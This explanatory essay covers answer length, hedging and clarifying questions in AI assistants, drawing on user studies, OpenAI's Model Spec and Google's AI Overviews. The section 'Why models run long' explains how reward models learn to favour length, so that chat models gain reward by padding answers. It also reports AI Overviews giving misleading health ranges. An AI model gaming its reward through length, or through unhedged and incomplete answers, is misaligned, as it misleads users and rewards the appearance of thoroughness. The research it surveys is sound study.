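People who see an AI summary in their search results seldom click a link on the page. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. The median summary was 67 words long, which takes about 17 seconds to read, and lengths ranged from 7 to 369 words. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with a summary (26% of visits) than on a page without one (16%).

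Google called the study's method flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). Separately, the summaries may not explain the whole difference in clicks, because a question that Google can answer in 67 words may never have needed one. The searches with and without summaries also differed to begin with, since Google showed a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two.

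For chat assistants, the length of the opening request is informative. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok to the same people's searches and page visits in May 2026. They grouped this activity into episodes separated by at least 30 minutes of inactivity. In 59.5% of the episodes that involved an assistant, the person did no search and visited no page after first writing to it. In 31.6%, they took three or more further steps.

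Episodes that opened with a short request were more likely to end with the assistant. There was no further step in 72% of episodes when the opening request had one to three words, compared with 48% when it had more than twenty. The type of task made much less difference, with no further step in 55% of episodes for looking up a fact, 60% for learning about a subject and 55% for comparing options. Among fact lookups, the share still fell from 63% to 40% as requests got longer.

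This is useful because a model can measure the length of a request but can't observe what the person will do next. Iannelli and Ai recommend treating a self-contained answer to a brief request as a success. For a long request, they think the answer should help the person continue, for example by naming options worth comparing or pages worth reading. Request length is only a rough guide, though, since nearly half of the longest requests went no further either. They also did not test whether longer answers worked better for long requests.

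About 41% of the episodes were jobs such as drafting, editing and coding rather than searches for information, and these need neither treatment. The right length depends on what the person wants made. If someone asks for a reply to their landlord, the answer should be as long as such a message normally is, with little added around it.

The two researchers work at a company, Scrunch AI, and a contract with their data supplier prevents them from saying how many people were in the sample. In a later version of their paper, based on data from February and March 2026, they are more careful about what a lack of web activity means. Of the sessions with no web activity in the 30 minutes after the assistant's last message, 49.5% had some within six hours. Much of that was probably unrelated browsing, but the absence of a search does not prove that the answer was enough.

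Few people are likely to look for a warning that a short answer leaves out. Users ran searches plainly meant to check the assistant's answer after about 1% of episodes, or 6% by a generous count, and Pew's participants clicked a summary's links on 1% of visits. If the ibuprofen answer omits the kidney risk, most people will not learn of it from the sources underneath.

### Why models run long

Models tend to write more than the situation needs, and their training explains much of it. Developers commonly show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' preferences. They then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

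Suppose raters pick the longer answer somewhat more often, perhaps because it looks more thorough. A reward model can detect length more easily than correctness, so it can predict many of the raters' choices from length alone. The chat model then earns a higher score by writing more. Users' ratings may not correct the problem, because longer explanations also tend to raise people's trust, whether or not the answer is right.

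Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found strong evidence of this in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). In three settings, most of the improvement in reward during training came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the gains that this kind of training normally brings. They traced the bias mainly to the reward models, which had learned it from the preference data. They tried several corrections, including a penalty for length and preference data in which long answers did not win more often, with mixed results.

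Automatic evaluations can have the same bias. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a language model judges other models' answers, rewarded longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) describes a statistical correction that estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. The correction raised the leaderboard's correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

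A longer answer is often better because it contains more, so correcting for length may remove some real quality along with the padding. A more serious problem is that these corrections change the average length of answers, while the right length depends on where the answer will appear. A rater at a desk, paid to read both answers to the end, is a poor stand-in for someone with wet hands asking a speaker about an oven temperature. A length penalty would help that person, but it would also shorten the chat answer to someone comparing three mortgages. Raters' choices could teach a model the difference only if the raters knew the interface, and preferably saw or heard the answer in it.

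Changing the length of answers can also have side effects. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant this version to improve response length, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content.

### How OpenAI adjusts length by product

Companies can also adjust length after training, product by product. OpenAI has published the most detail about this, and its most specific advice is about voice. Its *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide*, for developers who build voice products, recommends spelling out what "concise" means for each kind of reply instead of simply telling the model to be concise.

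| Kind of reply | Suggested length in speech |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | One or two short sentences |
| Result of a lookup | The result, then only the next useful action |
| Comparison of options | The main differences and tradeoffs, and whom each option suits |
| Troubleshooting | One step at a time, unless the person asks for the whole procedure |
| Progress update during a delay | One short sentence, and rarely more than two |

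The troubleshooting rule works well because the user can easily reply after each step. Someone crouching behind a router can carry out one instruction and say "done", but would forget the fourth of six. The comparison rule allows more words because a comparison has to include the differences to be useful.

A spoken answer sometimes needs to be longer than a written one. When the model confirms an account number, OpenAI wants it to read the digits out one by one, since reading them as a single large number can hide a mistake. At other times the model shouldn't answer at all. A microphone picks up televisions, hold music and conversations between other people, and models tend to reply to them. OpenAI suggests giving the model a "wait" tool that it can call to stay silent, so that it doesn't interrupt people to say it is still there.

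OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to make answers in the ChatGPT app shorter. It presented GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default model on May 5, as less wordy and less heavily formatted. In one example, a user asks how to tell a coworker to stop talking all the time, and the new model's reply has 30.2% fewer words than the old one's. OpenAI acknowledged that the older reply was more complete, particularly in its list of things not to do, but judged it too elaborate for a casual question. This is a single example chosen by the company, so it doesn't show how much shorter answers became in general. On May 28 OpenAI updated the model again, promising fewer responses that were too long or had too many bullet points.

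The October changes dealt with format as well as length. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), from October 7 GPT-6 could choose between plain text, visuals and interactive elements such as a calculator or a bill splitter. A bill splitter is more useful than a paragraph of any length to someone dividing a restaurant bill. GPT-6 could also begin answering while it was still thinking or using tools, and add further findings later. That suits a screen, where people can start reading early and see the additions. It would suit a smart speaker less well, because a listener may act on the first part before hearing the rest.

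On October 29, OpenAI made GPT-6's chat answers more concise and less flattering for people on the Free and Go plans and those who are not signed in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's notices. On the Plus and Pro plans, the change applied only to the fallback model that takes over when someone reaches their message limit. This may be simply because the plans run different versions of GPT-6, though shorter answers also cost less to produce. A reviewer who judges ChatGPT's answers from a Plus account may be looking at longer ones than people on the free plan receive.

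## Expressing uncertainty in a short answer and in a conversation

When a model has to shorten an answer, it often cuts the *hedging* first. Hedging is wording that tells the reader an answer may be wrong or incomplete, such as "probably" or "this depends on your age". A search summary or a spoken reply has room for a few such words at most, and the model may not get a later turn to add what it left out.

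A chat app has room for many caveats, but too many can obscure the answer. Over several turns, the person can ask how sure the model is and the model can correct itself, but a hedge can also get lost. Suppose a model helping to plan a dinner says that the fishmonger probably closes at six. Twenty turns later, it draws up a timetable with a stop there at a quarter to six and leaves out the "probably". In a long conversation, the model should repeat a hedge when the person is about to act on the uncertain claim.

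### The arithmetic of a disclaimer

Many products print the same warning under every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes". Suppose a person knows that the model is right 90% of the time. They should think any given answer is 90% likely to be right, both before and after reading the warning. The warning may inform someone who believed the model never made mistakes, but only the first time they read it.

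Now suppose the model hedges only its least reliable answers. Out of every 100 answers, it hedges 20, and 12 of those are right. It gets 90 right in all, so 78 of the other 80 are right.

| | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer on everything | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Selective hedging: hedged answers | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Selective hedging: the rest | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |

The reader can now tell an answer with a 60% chance of being right from one with a 97.5% chance, though the model is no more accurate than before. Someone who checks only the 20 hedged answers will find 8 of the 10 mistakes. If every answer carried a disclaimer, they would have to check about 80 to find as many.

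All of this depends on the model hedging the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it hedged 20 answers at random, about 18 of them would be correct, and the hedge would be as uninformative as the disclaimer. Better models give people even less reason to read the disclaimer, because once a model is right 99% of the time, 99 of every 100 disclaimers appear under a correct answer.

### What models know about their own answers

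A language model's internal confidence is a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right, but people can't pick up that confidence from the answer itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people in the US. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all old by now. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, which users don't normally see.

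The comparison measures how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 60%. With ties counted as half, the example in the table scores 83%, so it assumes a model somewhat better at spotting its own mistakes than these three were.

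In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose with the certainty of the opening. When the researchers kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This second result came from reanalyzing existing data, and the researchers did not test a model that chose its own wording.

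However, matching the wording did not help participants choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions. Most of them didn't know the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge can lead someone to doubt an answer without helping them find a better one, so it is more useful when it comes with another source to consult, such as a pharmacist or the instructions on the packet.

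Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. People trusted long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a bare nine-word statement. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that people will trust a claim more in a chat app than in a search summary because the chat answer is longer. If so, a chat answer needs a plainer hedge than a summary does for the same amount of doubt.

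Having a model state its confidence as a number can make users overconfident if the number is too high. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 1,100 people who answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 6 percentage points and their confidence by 11. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose by 7.5 points and confidence by 16.

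*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The figures move in steps of four points, so each probably comes from about 25 judgments, and small differences mean little. But if a model introduces an answer that is 60% likely to be right with "I'm not sure, maybe", almost nobody will use it. That does no harm when people can easily look the answer up, but it wastes a decent guess when they can't.

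### What a hedge does to people's decisions

The best evidence on hedges in search answers comes from *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Everyone could search the internet, and all but one group also saw answers attributed to an invented AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The AI was right on four of the eight questions.

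For two of the groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
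| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges made people significantly more accurate than no hedges. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller improvement that was not statistically significant. However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't prove that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's not clear".

Kim and colleagues chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were right. They still helped, apparently because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. When a system is wrong half the time, almost anything that makes people check is worthwhile. If a system is right 90% of the time, random hedges would mostly waste people's time. They can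 also make people less accurate. When the AI was right, participants who saw impersonal hedges answered correctly 94.8% of the time without a hedge and 83.1% of the time with one.

People also inferred different reasons for the doubt from the two wordings. Those who saw "I'm not sure" more often attributed it to the AI's own limits (20.7%, against 7.4% for "it's not clear"). Those who saw "it's not clear" more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question (51.5%, against 41.3%). A model should therefore use the wording that fits the real reason. If it couldn't find a reliable source, it can say so in the first person. If doctors disagree, it should say that they do, because "I'm not sure" would hide the disagreement.

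First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives a company a commercial reason to drop them.

The group without AI did best and took the least time, at 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13 for people who saw answers without hedges. But the AI in that study was wrong half the time. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested a tool that was usually right. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, using either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length.

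On the four routine pairs, people using the AI tool were as accurate as people using ordinary search and took about half as long (1.6 minutes, against 3.4). The fifth pair included a vehicle whose cargo space the tool tended to get wrong, giving the figure with the back seats up instead of folded down. Accuracy on that pair was 93% with ordinary search and 47% with the AI tool. No one who received the wrong figure searched for it again. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

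In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool, and the researchers marked doubtful numbers in red for some of them. On the pair designed to cause errors, accuracy was 26% without marks, 53% with red marks alone, and 58% when the tool also marked confident numbers in green. Many people who saw a red number asked a second question to check it. Color adds no words, so it could suit a search page where even a short clause is hard to fit.

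*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports less encouraging results from an experiment that followed Kim and colleagues' design. It had 192 participants and used answers from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of the eight medical questions. The experiment tested three ways of displaying the model's uncertainty: one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of its reasoning, and red shading behind individual words. None of these made people more accurate. Shading individual words made them agree with the AI more often (73% of the time, against 67% with no display). Scoring each step made them less likely to open the links or search the web.

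One likely reason red marks worked for the SUVs but not for the medical questions is that the SUV marks were accurate by design. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the tool the true measurements for everything except the first search on the last pair, so nearly all the low-confidence numbers appeared where it was wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's confidence unadjusted, and models are often confident when they are wrong. Accuracy may not be the only reason, since the medical questions were also harder to check and shading whole sentences is messier than marking a few numbers. Still, the contrast fits the arithmetic. A company that wants to display its model's uncertainty should first test whether low confidence reliably signals errors.

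Lower trust does not always change people's behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that answers questions about research papers and shows the evidence for each claim. In a test, 26 people trusted the model less with this interface than with a plain one, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly.

These experiments tested answers on a screen, and in the largest one people could not ask the AI a follow-up question. Advice about hedging in speech or over a long conversation must therefore be partly extrapolated from these results.

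### The case of Google's health summaries

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, have been a public test of hedging in a short answer. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of them gave wrong medical advice. *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, mentions dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease.

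One of the searches was "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to Gizmodo's account of the Guardian's findings, the overview gave "masses of numbers, little context" and made no allowance for sex or ethnicity. The ranges left out factors that normal values depend on, yet they still looked careful because a range allows for more than one normal value. Someone with a worrying result could have found it inside the range on the screen and decided not to call the doctor.

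Google removed the overview for that search and for a similar one about liver function tests, and people then saw short excerpts from ordinary results instead. According to Android Authority, the removal covered only specific phrases, so anyone who worded the question differently may still have received a summary.

In February the Guardian reported on where Google put the disclaimers for its AI health overviews, in a story the Irish Examiner also ran as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. People saw no disclaimer when an overview first appeared. They had to click "Show more" and read to the end to find, in smaller, lighter type, advice to consult a professional and a warning that "AI responses may include mistakes". Google did not deny this, but a spokesperson said the overviews often recommend medical attention within the summary itself, when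 appropriate. By the time of the story, Google had removed overviews for some medical searches but not all.

Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan asked for the disclaimer to be moved to the start and set in type as large as the rest. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, argued that disclaimers interrupt people's automatic trust and prompt them to think more critically.

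They are right that few people will see a warning behind a click. Moving it to the top would at least make it visible, and Kim and colleagues' results show that even an uninformative hedge can make some people check. But the hedges in that study stood out because they appeared on only half the answers. A line at the top of every health overview would be the same whether the overview was right or wrong, so the person with the liver result still wouldn't know which number to doubt. The major AI platforms already show similar warnings, and as Villavicencio and colleagues point out, people often accept wrong answers anyway.

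Google's own defense suggests a better remedy, which is to put advice inside the summary, where it can change with the question if the system recognizes which questions need it. For the liver search, one 17-word sentence might have been enough: "These ranges vary with age, sex and ethnicity, so use the range printed on your lab report." It tells the person what is uncertain and where to find the right figure.

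In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). In October the "AI Overview" label was missing from some desktop results, though it still appeared on phones (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*). Without the label, a reader loses the most basic sign that a model wrote the text.

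### Ways to signal doubt

| Signal | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in the answer, such as "it depends on your age" | Any interface where a person gets the answer | Vague wording means different things to different people |
| A link to a source | Search pages and chat apps | Few people open it |
| A range, such as "two to four hours" | Search and chat, or speech if it has only two numbers | It misleads if the answer leaves out what the range depends on |
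| No summary at all | Search pages, which have other results to show | On a smart speaker, it leaves the person with nothing |
| A spoken hedge, such as "probably" | Smart speakers | The listener can't go back to it |
| A confidence score in its own field | Programmatic use | Software will act on the number even if it is too high |

A link is a good addition to a hedge but a poor replacement for one. Links let people check an answer, but Pew found that hardly anyone clicks the ones in a search summary. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when the source gives little support. One of Kim and colleagues' participants assumed an answer was right whenever the title of a linked page agreed with it. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews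 had no support in the page they cited.

When a search page doesn't have a good enough answer to summarize, showing no summary is reasonable because the ordinary results are just below. This is different from declining because an answer could do harm. On a smart speaker, the nearest equivalent is to briefly admit the gap and suggest a next step, such as "I don't have a reliable answer, but the leaflet in the box will have one."

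A spoken hedge has to be brief. At 150 words a minute, "probably" takes less than half a second and "I'm not sure, but" takes about a second and a half, so keeping the answer short doesn't justify leaving the hedge out. The hedge should come before the claim or in the same sentence.

When a program reads the model's output, a separate field for uncertainty lets the software act on it. For example, a bank that sorts its email automatically could send every message with a low confidence score to a member of staff. The developer should first check the scores against a sample of correct answers, for the same reason that a company should test how its model expresses uncertainty before showing it to people.

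### Hedging the ibuprofen answer

The doubt in the ibuprofen question is mostly about the person. Ibuprofen's effects on blood pressure are well known, but the model doesn't know which tablets the person takes, and its answer should say so. "I'm not sure whether ibuprofen is safe" would suggest that the model lacks medical knowledge, and "it's unclear" would suggest that doctors don't know the answer.

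In the search summary, it can replace the opening sentence and add only five words:

> It depends on which tablets you take, so check with a pharmacist first.

The rest of the summary can stay as it was.

In the chat app, the model can separate what it knows from what it doesn't:

> It's well established that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, but I can't yet judge how risky it would be for you, because that depends on which blood pressure tablets you take. If they're water tablets, or the name ends in -pril or -sartan, ibuprofen could also harm your kidneys, so it's safest not to take it unless a pharmacist or doctor says you can. With most other tablets the risk to your kidneys is lower, but it's still worth checking.

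A model should leave out statements that everyone is different, that it is only an AI, or that its answer is general information. It could attach these to any medical answer, including the ones it is surest of, so together they amount to a blanket disclaimer.

If the person replies that the tablets are amlodipine, which is in neither of the riskier groups, the model should drop most of its hedging because most of the doubt is gone. It can say that the kidney risk is lower, keep the point about blood pressure, and still suggest checking with the pharmacist. It doesn't need to repeat that suggestion every time the conversation returns to the back pain.

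## When to ask a question back

In the chat about the bad back, the model was mainly unsure which tablets the person took, and it could find out by asking. A model asks a *clarifying question* before it answers, to find out what the person means or needs. A *follow-up offer* comes after the answer and invites another turn, as in "Would you like a shopping list for that?" The two can look alike in a transcript, but a clarifying question delays the answer, while the person can ignore an offer because they already have the answer.

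A reply can give useful advice and also ask for missing information. The ibuprofen reply included provisional advice, followed by the question "What are your tablets called?" The person could act on the advice immediately, and their response would let the model finish answering.

### Weighing a guess against a question

A model should ask when the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the cost of a wrong guess, exceeds the cost of asking.

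Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model has misread a request, and a wrong answer would waste 60 seconds of the person's time. Guessing then wastes 18 seconds on average. In a chat app, reading and answering a short question might take 10 seconds, so the model should ask. In a search box it might take 25 seconds, because the person has to go back and retype the query, so the model should answer right away. In programmatic use nobody can reply, so the model should proceed and state its assumption if the format allows.

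With the same 60-second loss, a question is worth asking once the chance of a misreading passes 17% in the chat app (10 divided by 60) or 42% in the search box.

These numbers can't be known exactly, but the rule shows what would change the decision. Stating an assumption often serves the same purpose as asking a question and takes less time. If the model opens with "Assuming you mean a gas oven", the person can spot a wrong guess in the first line and correct it in perhaps 15 seconds instead of 60. Guessing then wastes 4.5 seconds on average, so even in the chat app the model should answer first.

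This way of thinking is older than language models. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes LookOut, a calendar program that estimated from a person's email whether they wanted to schedule an event. Its designer, Eric Horvitz, weighed the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting, asking and doing nothing.

### OpenAI's rules on questions

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec reserves clarifying questions and follow-up offers for interactive settings. There, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. It should first look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. When given a task, it should usually attempt it and mention what would improve the result. It should hold off only if a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

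Two of OpenAI's examples suggest that a model should guess what the user means when one meaning is much more likely than the others, and ask when it isn't. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, list some colleges and invite a correction. OpenAI counts asking "New York or Minnesota?" as a violation. But if someone asks for the roster of the Giants without any context, OpenAI counts guessing as the violation. The model should ask whether they mean the baseball team in San Francisco, the football team in New York or the baseball team in Japan.

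Most people who ask about colleges in Rochester probably mean the one in New York. If nine in ten do, and a wrong guess again wastes 60 seconds, guessing wastes 6 seconds on average, which is less time than a question takes in chat. If people who ask for the Giants' roster are split evenly between two teams, guessing wastes 30 seconds on average. When the model's memory includes that the user supports San Francisco, little doubt remains, and OpenAI wants it to give that team's roster without asking.

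OpenAI also wants the AI to ask questions first when someone asks for help with a Valentine's card to their husband, because a generic card would be little use. The person may need a minute to think of a memory to include, but the card needs that memory anyway.

A wrong guess sometimes does much more harm than wasting time. In one example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the model to ask for the name of the medication, and counts "It looks like ibuprofen" as a violation. A mistake about a pill could injure someone, so the model should ask even when a mistake is unlikely.

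A model should also ask before taking actions that are hard to undo. When a user asks for a trip to London with flights, hotel and transfers, OpenAI's approved reply lists the model's assumptions, including a $4,000 budget, and asks for approval once. OpenAI warns that people may get used to approving everything if the model often asks them to confirm trivial steps. The model can also choose actions that are easier to reverse instead of asking more often. When a user wants old promotional emails deleted, OpenAI's approved reply proposes archiving them so that the user can recover them.

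In a coding tool, the timing of a question can matter more than its wording. If the model works for an hour before asking which database to use, the developer may have gone home, leaving the work to wait until morning. OpenAI recommends asking while starting on preliminary work, which avoids most of this delay.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI still wants the model to seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative under the October 2026 revision. The model should also check when it expects a person might not endorse their own request on reflection. OpenAI's example is an angry email that its sender might regret.

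Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI now wants the model to grasp what people actually want rather than follow their instructions word for word. This could lead to fewer questions, because a model that infers more from context has less to ask, or to more, because a model that looks for second thoughts the user might have could find a reason to question almost any request. OpenAI limits this by letting the model raise a consideration but not treat a decision it predicts someone will make as one they have already made. With the angry email, that seems to let the model ask "Do you want to sleep on it?" once before helping.

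### How people respond to questions

Search engines asked clarifying questions long before chat assistants became popular, usually with a row of clickable answers. Zamani and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), studied more than 74.6 million appearances of such questions in Bing. The number of suggested answers made little difference to how often users clicked. They clicked on questions with two answers at 0.95 times the average rate, and on questions with more at 1.03 to 1.05 times. Specific questions did better than vague ones, according to *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field.

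The survey also points out that people can skip a question on a results page and go straight to the links, whereas a spoken system has to choose between asking and answering. The 25-second delay in the search box therefore applies only when the question replaces the answer. If the page shows both, and the person can reply with one click, the question adds little more than the time it takes to read. On a smart speaker, "Which tablets do you take?" takes only two seconds to say, but the person may have to go upstairs for the packet before they can reply.

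People may click on a clarifying question that interests them even if it doesn't help them. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) measures satisfaction instead. Longer questions that focused on one aspect of the topic tended to be more useful, as did subjective and positively worded ones. Length probably helps because it leaves room to show what the system already understands. For example, "Are you looking for a painkiller that is safe with blood pressure tablets?" is easier to answer than "What do you mean?"

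*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou et al., 2023), a user study of web search, found that good clarifying questions improved people's searching and their satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did harm. A model that can't produce a good question should probably make its best guess.

People will answer many questions when they can see the point of them. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou et al., 2020) tested a system that asked people about a product they were trying to find. Participants answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66% to 84% found the system helpful. Most kept going until they reached the product, though some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Shopping suits this format unusually well because each answer visibly narrows the choice.

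Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for, but the decision rule assumed that asking removes all doubt. If the model would still be wrong 15% of the time after hearing the reply, the question cuts the expected loss from 18 seconds to 9. That saving is less than the 10 seconds the question takes in the chat app, so it is no longer worth asking. A model should therefore prefer questions that people can answer accurately. Most people can read a name off a packet, but many would struggle to say whether their tablets are ACE inhibitors.

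### Why models guess instead

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used conversation logs to study grounding, the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. In these logs, models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early grounding failures also predicted later breakdowns in the conversation.

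The size of the gap depends on the comparison. Some of the human conversations were about booking hotels and restaurants, where asking questions is most of the job, and the models were older. But early misunderstandings were linked to later breakdowns, which is a reason to ask near the start of a conversation, before either side relies much on a wrong guess.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) tested how well models handle requests that arrive gradually. The researchers split complete requests, such as programming problems, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the complete request at once. The models did nearly as well as on the original requests when all the pieces came in a single message, so information lost in the splitting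 doesn't explain most of the drop. The models tended to guess at missing details, attempt a full solution too early, and then rely on that attempt even after new information contradicted it.

These results support asking before attempting a solution. They also suggest that asking has a drawback, because it spreads the request over more turns. A model could reduce this problem by restating the whole request, including the new detail, before it starts work. In a chat, the restatement can be a single sentence, which also gives the person a chance to catch a mistake.

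Models guess partly because developers often train them on single replies. Take the request that a model misreads 30% of the time, and suppose raters compare an immediate answer with a clarifying question. Of every 100 raters, 70 get the answer they wanted and prefer it to the question. Even if the other 30 all prefer the question, the immediate answer wins 70 to 30. The reward model therefore learns to score asking lower, even though asking would have saved people in the chat app an average of 8 seconds each.

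The raters' choices show which reply they preferred, but not how serious a wrong guess would have been. Raters who see only one reply also never see the later turn in which the question proves useful. And if someone else wrote the request, a rater may not notice that it was ambiguous and so may think a confident answer to one interpretation is complete.

*CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, describes a way to train a model for the whole conversation. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the exchange for several turns. The training rewards the reply based on how the conversation turns out, including whether the task succeeds and how much effort the user has to put in. A question that leads to a better document can therefore receive a higher reward than a fast but generic draft.

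The researchers tested the trained model with 201 people. Compared with the baseline models, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The time reduction is the more persuasive result, because a model that had only learned to ask more questions would probably have made people slower. The method depends on how well the simulated user imitates a real one. A simulated user never gets bored or closes the window, so a developer who trains this way should check that the model hasn't learned to ask more than real people will tolerate.

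Whole-conversation training doesn't by itself teach a model to adjust to different interfaces. If every simulated conversation takes place in a chat app, the model will learn how much trouble a question causes there. It could then ask too many questions on a smart speaker, where each extra turn is slower, and in programmatic use, where a question may break the software that receives it.

### Offers after the answer

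A follow-up offer is less of a burden on the person than a clarifying question, but a model can attach one to every answer. A 12-word offer takes 3 seconds to read. If accepting it would save someone a minute, one person in 20 has to accept for the total time saved to equal the time spent reading. On a smart speaker the same offer takes nearly 5 seconds to hear, and the listener can't skip it, so about one in 12 would have to accept.

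Some offers also delay information the model should have included. For example, the question "Would you like that in Fahrenheit as well?" takes longer to read than the Fahrenheit temperature would.

| Offer at the end of a chat answer | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| "What are your tablets called? I can check whether they are among the riskier ones." | Keep it, because the reply could change the advice |
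| "I can turn this menu into a shopping list." | Keep it if the person may not know that the app can do this |
| "Would you like that in Fahrenheit as well?" | Give the conversion instead |
| "Shall I explain that more clearly?" | Rewrite the explanation |
| "Is there anything else you'd like to know?" | Cut it, because the person can see the text box |

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says the model should use questions to help tailor the conversation to the user's interests and goals, "not merely to keep the conversation going". It also tells the model not to close the conversation with phrases such as "Enjoy!" before the user has signaled the end. A model can follow both instructions by giving its answer and stopping.

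OpenAI's own examples don't always make the distinction clear. In one, a user remarks that it's incredible how planets keep circling the sun. The approved reply explains orbits and then asks whether this makes the user wonder about other aspects of astronomy. It's hard to see how the user's answer would help tailor the explanation. A second reply ends by offering to explain the science more clearly. OpenAI rejects it for its detached tone and doesn't mention the offer. Both replies come from a section where OpenAI told the model to be curious, and Mowshowitz lists "be curious" among the instructions OpenAI removed in October 2026. Without that instruction, there is one less reason for the model to end an explanation with a question.

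Companies have a commercial reason to like these questions, since a person who answers one stays longer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In August 2025, OpenAI had written that it cared less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. Anthropic similarly writes in its constitution that it wants people to return to Claude because it is useful to them and not out of compulsion.

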